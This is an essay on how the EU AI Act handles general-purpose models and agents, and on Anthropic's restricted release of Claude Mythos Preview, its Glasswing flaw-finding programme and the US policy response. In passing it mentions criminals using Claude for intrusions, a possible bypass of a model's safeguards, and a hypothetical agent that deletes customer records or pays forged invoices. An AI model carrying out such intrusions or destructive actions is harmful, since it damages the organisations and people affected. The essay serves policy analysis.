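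The April 2021 draft of the Act dealt badly with cases such as a recruiter using a general-purpose model to filter CVs. The company that made the model had not intended it for hiring, and the recruiter had not developed anything, so neither clearly counted as the provider of a high-risk system. The draft made anyone who changed the purpose of a high-risk system responsible for it, but it had no clear equivalent rule for someone who turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A firm selling a purpose-built CV filter would have had to meet every requirement, while the recruiter could have got the same result with no checks.

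If the law waits until someone uses a general model for hiring, any bias from the training data has already reached every product built on it. Treating every general model as high-risk because someone might rank applicants with it would be just as awkward, since a poetry app would then need the same paperwork as a hiring tool. AlgoSoc's *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) describes this dilemma and proposes a separate "general-risk" category for such models.

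### Five versions of the law

The Council of the European Union made the first attempt to fix this, a year before ChatGPT. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise draft dated 29 November, added an article exempting "general purpose AI systems", which perform tasks such as recognising speech, answering questions and translating. Anyone who used such a system for a purpose on the list would become its provider and take on the duties.

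The draft made the recruiter responsible for compliance, but the recruiter has never seen the training data and cannot show that it is representative. The model's maker only had to cooperate "as appropriate".

Later versions moved duties back towards the maker.

| Version | Duties of the model's maker | Duties of the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None, unless it offers the model for hiring | Probably none |
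| Council draft, November 2021 | Exempt; should cooperate as appropriate | Counts as the provider, with all high-risk duties |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk duties, with details left to the Commission; none if its instructions rule out all high-risk uses | Counts as the provider if the new purpose is high-risk |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks; for models that generate content, disclose that AI made it and summarise the copyrighted training data | Counts as the provider if it changes the system enough to make it high-risk |
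| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; more for the most capable models | Counts as the provider if the new purpose is high-risk |

According to AlgoSoc, the exception in the December 2022 version let a provider opt out by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, so one sentence in the terms of service might have shifted the whole burden back to the recruiter.

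In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act suggested treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk when they write complex texts without human oversight. A conservative colleague, Axel Voss, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". The Parliament dropped the idea and in June adopted separate duties for "foundation models", a term from Stanford University for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

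The Council and Parliament reached a deal with the Commission on 8 December 2023, after negotiations that *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes as an "unprecedented" 36-hour marathon. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks.

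The makers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments comes to 6 × 10²⁴, just under the line. Outside estimates put GPT-3, from 2020, at about 3 per cent of the threshold and GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice the threshold, so it separated the newest models of 2023 from those of a few years earlier. Export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s went wrong because they relied on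 a similar number. This time the Commission can change it without a new law.

### What ChatGPT changed

Some accounts trace the Act's problems to ChatGPT's release. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of systems like ChatGPT "surprised" EU legislators in 2023, and AlgoSoc argued that April that ChatGPT challenged the law's central concepts.

Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore a problem specialists already knew about. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation where Uuk works, and others had pointed out in August 2021 that the draft law was written for single-purpose systems. The Council's presidency took up the issue that November, the French government pursued it while holding the presidency in 2022, and the Council settled its position that December.

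The dates mostly support Uuk. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for the release to have changed a text that 27 governments had negotiated for months. Members of the Parliament had been debating general models since that summer. But Uuk helped to shape these provisions and has a reason to present the process as a success. His account also makes the November 2021 draft sound more promising than it was, since it would mainly have freed the makers of general models from any duty.

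Before ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying parts of the high-risk rules to a general-purpose model if it might be used for a purpose on the high-risk list. After ChatGPT, legislators wrote duties for all general-purpose models regardless of use, and further duties for the most powerful ones. Without ChatGPT, the Act would very likely still have had an article on general-purpose AI, but probably a weaker one, similar to the Council's December 2022 text.

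The new rules also reflect the product that made them urgent. The duties on copyright and training data respond to complaints from writers, artists and publishers about text and image generators in 2023. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest identifying a general-purpose model partly by whether it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A powerful model that controlled robots and produced no words would not clearly meet that test.

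### Lobbying over who carries the burden

Companies also did much to shape the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in the previous four years, and one in ten was with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the high-risk proposal was under discussion. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry.

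In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that rules should depend on how risky each application is, regardless of the technology behind it. OpenAI had argued much the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The Commission had taken this approach in its original draft, with scoring tools and product safety in mind. By 2023 the approach also suited the makers of general models, because it would have left most of the duties with their customers. This suggests that an early idea of a technology can outlast the examples it was based on when a powerful group finds it useful.

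Some of the resistance to binding rules for foundation models came from European governments. In 2023 France hoped that its start-up Mistral would produce a rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had a similar hope for Aleph Alpha. That November, both countries and Italy opposed the rules, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The final law kept the rules in a lighter form.

It is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed. Corporate Europe Observatory's account, published before the final deal, had a heading about an act "with no teeth left", but the model duties passed the following month. Lobbyists' meetings are evidence of access, which need not mean influence. The Parliament abandoned high-risk status for all general models soon after the busiest month of lobbying. But academics with no product to sell had also warned that giving all these models that status would over-regulate,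 and Voss's objection was sound enough on its merits.

Companies may have gained more on the older part of the law. Uber complained that the proposal treated every AI system used in employment as high-risk. The final Act lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk rules if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. More than a hundred civil society groups had called an earlier version of this exception a dangerous loophole, and the Parliament's lawyers had also criticised it.

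### The delay of 2026

The Commission planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were meant to follow. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules. According to the National Law Review, systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the standards.

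The amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The amendment also added the ban on tools that make fake intimate images.

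As of December 2026, the Commission can therefore fine the maker of a chatbot's underlying model for a poor summary of its training data, but the rules inspired by cases like COMPAS and the Dutch benefits model do not yet apply. When they do, almost seven years will have passed since the Dutch government fell. (Other laws have not stood still. European data protection law already limits purely automated decisions about people, and the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority under it.)

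The difference is partly due to how the two sets of rules work. The model duties fall on a few dozen companies and rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories can use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies, schools and public offices in every member state, and need standards precise enough for an engineer to test against. But ministers and journalists were also talking about chatbots in 2025 and 2026, and seldom about credit scores. The delay might have met more resistance if a new benefits scandal had been in the news.

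### Rules for chatbots and the agents that followed

The Act never mentions AI agents, but its final definition of an AI system includes them, since it covers machines that work with some autonomy and make decisions that affect "physical or virtual environments". Agents also raise the problem of purpose again and make it harder to solve.

Suppose a manager tells an office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent searches professional networks, reads 200 profiles, picks five people and writes to them. Nobody asked it to rank applicants, but it had to do so to finish the task. By giving the system a new purpose, the manager is supposed to become the provider of a high-risk system, and may not know it. The agent's maker may have ruled out hiring in its terms of service. The recruiter who pasted in CVs at least chose the sensitive use.

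The Act's requirement that people be able to supervise a high-risk system and stop it also fits agents poorly. Supervision is practical when software returns one score and an official decides what to do with it. If an agent takes 200 steps and a person spends half a minute on each, the review takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than the job would have taken. In practice the supervisor will read a summary or approve only a few steps, such as sending an email or making a payment. The Act doesn't specify which steps those should be.

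The rules that followed ChatGPT suit agents somewhat better. The basic ones help little, because a summary of training data doesn't show whether an agent will delete the wrong files. The extra duties for the most capable models suit agents much better. The Code of Practice calls for the makers of these models to assess the risks of cyberattacks and of people losing control of a system. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether to add it to this group. These provisions came from worries about future systems and had little to do with what ChatGPT could do in 2023.

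The Act's extra duties for larger models apply to the model itself, but much of what an agent can do comes from what others add later. A software company may give it a memory, passwords and permission to spend money long after the model's maker finished testing. If the company builds on a smaller model, the extra duties do not apply, however much access the agent has. An agent that wipes a firm's customer records or pays a forged invoice would usually fall outside the high-risk list as well, because that list covers uses such as hiring, scoring people and policing. The victims would have to rely on contracts and general liability law.

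The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the list already covers, so a category for agents would need another amendment. Such an amendment is more feasible than Europe's experience with genetically modified crops would suggest. The 2026 amendment took eight months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, although an approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to hurry.

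## AI hacking and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

An AI agent that can finish a long programming job can also search other people's software for mistakes, including ones that would let an intruder in. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at this. Within two months President Trump signed an order about models with such skills.

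### Intrusions in 2025

Hackers were using AI before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets and got into a few of them. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents.

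AI hacking had begun well before Mythos made it famous, and models had also been improving at it steadily. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was giving the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations. They would use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unfixed for 27 years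 in an operating system known for its security.

Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and Anthropic was letting more organisations join.

Nearly all the work Anthropic described was defensive, because the partners were looking for flaws to fix. But people mostly thought about attack, believing that AI could now break into almost anything and that safety depended on keeping it from the wrong people. Anthropic had encouraged this view by warning that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for public safety and national security "could be severe". IAPS urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

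Some people were skeptical from the start. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. In 2019, OpenAI had held back a text generator for fear of misuse, and the eventual release caused little trouble. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an explanatory video within days of the Mythos announcement, was later asked whether people had overstated the model's abilities. He put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

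### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way to use that flaw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers these two skills separately in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Mythos Preview was a real advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (likely range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some critics had called the two models equal based on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview.

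The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 organisations, and the number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and

$$\text{flaws found} = \text{money spent} \times \text{flaws found per dollar}.$$

May's figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level. An older model with 3.6 times the budget might have matched it if there were enough easy flaws to find.

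The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so this result is weak evidence about neglected software, where a similar search might find much more.

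The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. These findings make Mythos Preview a large advance in a fast-moving field, but a less sudden one than many people thought.

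### A hundred thousand flaws

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts 93,450 flaws published between 1 January and 9 November 2026. At that pace, the year's total will be about 109,000.

Even if attackers exploited only 1.4 per cent of those, to take an assumed figure, they would use about

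$$0.014 \times 109{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$$

of this year's flaws. On the other hand, a recorded flaw is usually one that somebody can now fix, so a higher count may partly mean that software is getting safer.

The best-known model found few of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 to Anthropic, about half of one per cent, and found that attackers had exploited two. The assumed exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent would predict six, but many of the 442 are recent and may still be exploited. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) adds that the public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products, so Anthropic's true share must be larger.

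Fixes have fallen far behind the discovery of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which it marked 217 as fixed. Cornelißen found that Anthropic had so far reported only 5,087 findings to the people who maintain the software, and that they had published fixes for 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the 217 figure, which could easily lead readers to conclude that almost nobody was acting on the warnings, although Anthropic had not yet sent most of the findings to maintainers.

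| Way of counting | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 217 | 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| Cornelißen, from Anthropic's dashboard | 629 | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12% |

Even 12 per cent is low after seven months. Anthropic itself calls human checking "the rate limiting step", and many of the unchecked findings may not be real. Outside firms had examined about 17 per cent of them and judged 94 per cent of those valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanner. (VulnCheck sells a rival view of the same market, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanner too, so neither is a neutral judge.)

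The backlog suggests that paying people to check and repair software would do at least as much good as keeping AI away from criminals, which is what someone who thinks of AI mainly as a tool for breaking into computers would try to do.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of technical failures disrupted American life between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the causes given by the organisations involved. Some of the links to AI came from other sources.

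| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office tools | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer | Microsoft denied any |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A network malfunction | None stated |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | A senator's office blamed patches |
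| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patches |

The government and the companies reported no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by an attack. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 per cent certain.

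People suspected AI anyway. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) calls it "the chief suspect" and describes unproven theories about hacking. On 17 November *Fortune* ran a headline describing bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". The next day it published *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), which gave a different explanation. It said AI was finding flaws so quickly that technical teams were rushing out patches, some of which broke things.

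Several people in a position to know attributed some of the outages to rushed patching. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that NSA systems had failed to restart after urgent patching of PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked patches to the NSA and banking failures, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the same explanation from the institutions themselves. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blames hurried security work. The bank had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. The hiring shows that the pressure was real, though a bank would probably prefer this explanation to careless testing.

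AI was therefore linked to the outages, but through defensive patching. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, describes the patching fairly, but under a headline saying that AI had "caused" the outages. Someone who read only the headline could take it as confirmation of an AI attack, much as Druckman and Bolsen's voters counted neutral studies as support for what they already believed.

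Before Mythos, people already suspected hackers when computer systems failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights, and its chief executive had to deny a cyberattack then too. Blaming AI was newer, but the patching story makes that guess half right. There are no polls from before and after to show how many people blamed AI.

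### Washington's response

The White House was already working on AI policy when Anthropic announced Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the model made officials speed up that work. In April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discussed the model with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not name Mythos, but the arrangements look a good deal like Project Glasswing:

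- The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers may volunteer to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", and the government helps to choose those partners.
- A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

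Federal prosecutors must also prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. The order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people pushed for a compulsory scheme, but that David Sacks, an influential outside adviser, secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit.

Ten days later the government used a far stronger power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the order to a possible way around the models' safeguards that adversaries might use.

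The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, and not only fear of AI hacking, may explain why the government restricted the company's models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable skills. If it had feared only the capability, it would have had reason to restrict those too. By October Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to approved security professionals, with three levels of access.

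Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models may well hesitate to refuse a request.

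### Other risks from the same models

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes Trump's executive order as governing AI mainly through cybersecurity and national security. But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. The same skills could help someone commit fraud or design a biological weapon.

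Hacking ability may still be a reasonable way to select models for review. If this ability comes from general skill, the models that pass the threshold will usually be the strongest at other things too. A model trained specially for biology would be the exception, since it could be dangerous and still fail every hacking test.

Early access would work less well against other AI risks. It helps with software because defenders can use the model to find a flaw before attackers do, and one patch can then protect everyone who installs it. Thirty days' notice would not give hospitals a vaccine against a new pathogen, and no patch stops scammers from using a cloned voice to ask a grandparent for bail money. The review also comes before a model's release to partners, but by then its developer may have been using it for some time. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement.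 The review could come too late to prevent damage inside the company that made the model.

The EU's rules are broader here, since the voluntary code for the most capable models covers loss of human control as well as hacking.

The American order therefore fits hacking, the model's famous use, much better than it fits the model's full range of capabilities. A government can deal with software first and other dangers later, so this focus need not be a distortion. It would become one if officials treated a model that passed the hacking review as safe in general.

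### After eight months

It is too early to tell whether the restriction worked. Attackers may have done less damage because defenders had a head start, or Mythos Preview may have added less to the danger than people feared. The figures so far fit both explanations, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

The rise in recorded flaws may also be temporary. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told *Fortune* that he hopes discoveries will peak and then fall as organisations repair their underlying software. If discoveries do fall, the patching rush and its outages should ease, and people may stop connecting AI with broken services.

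The rule is hard to assess while it stays secret. The law firm Paul Weiss warned in June that the government might never publish the classified tests. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covers. If the final threshold covers only a few models with exceptional hacking skills, later presidents could drop the scheme as easily as New York's schools dropped their block on ChatGPT. An unpublished framework could also expand to cover other risks without outsiders noticing.
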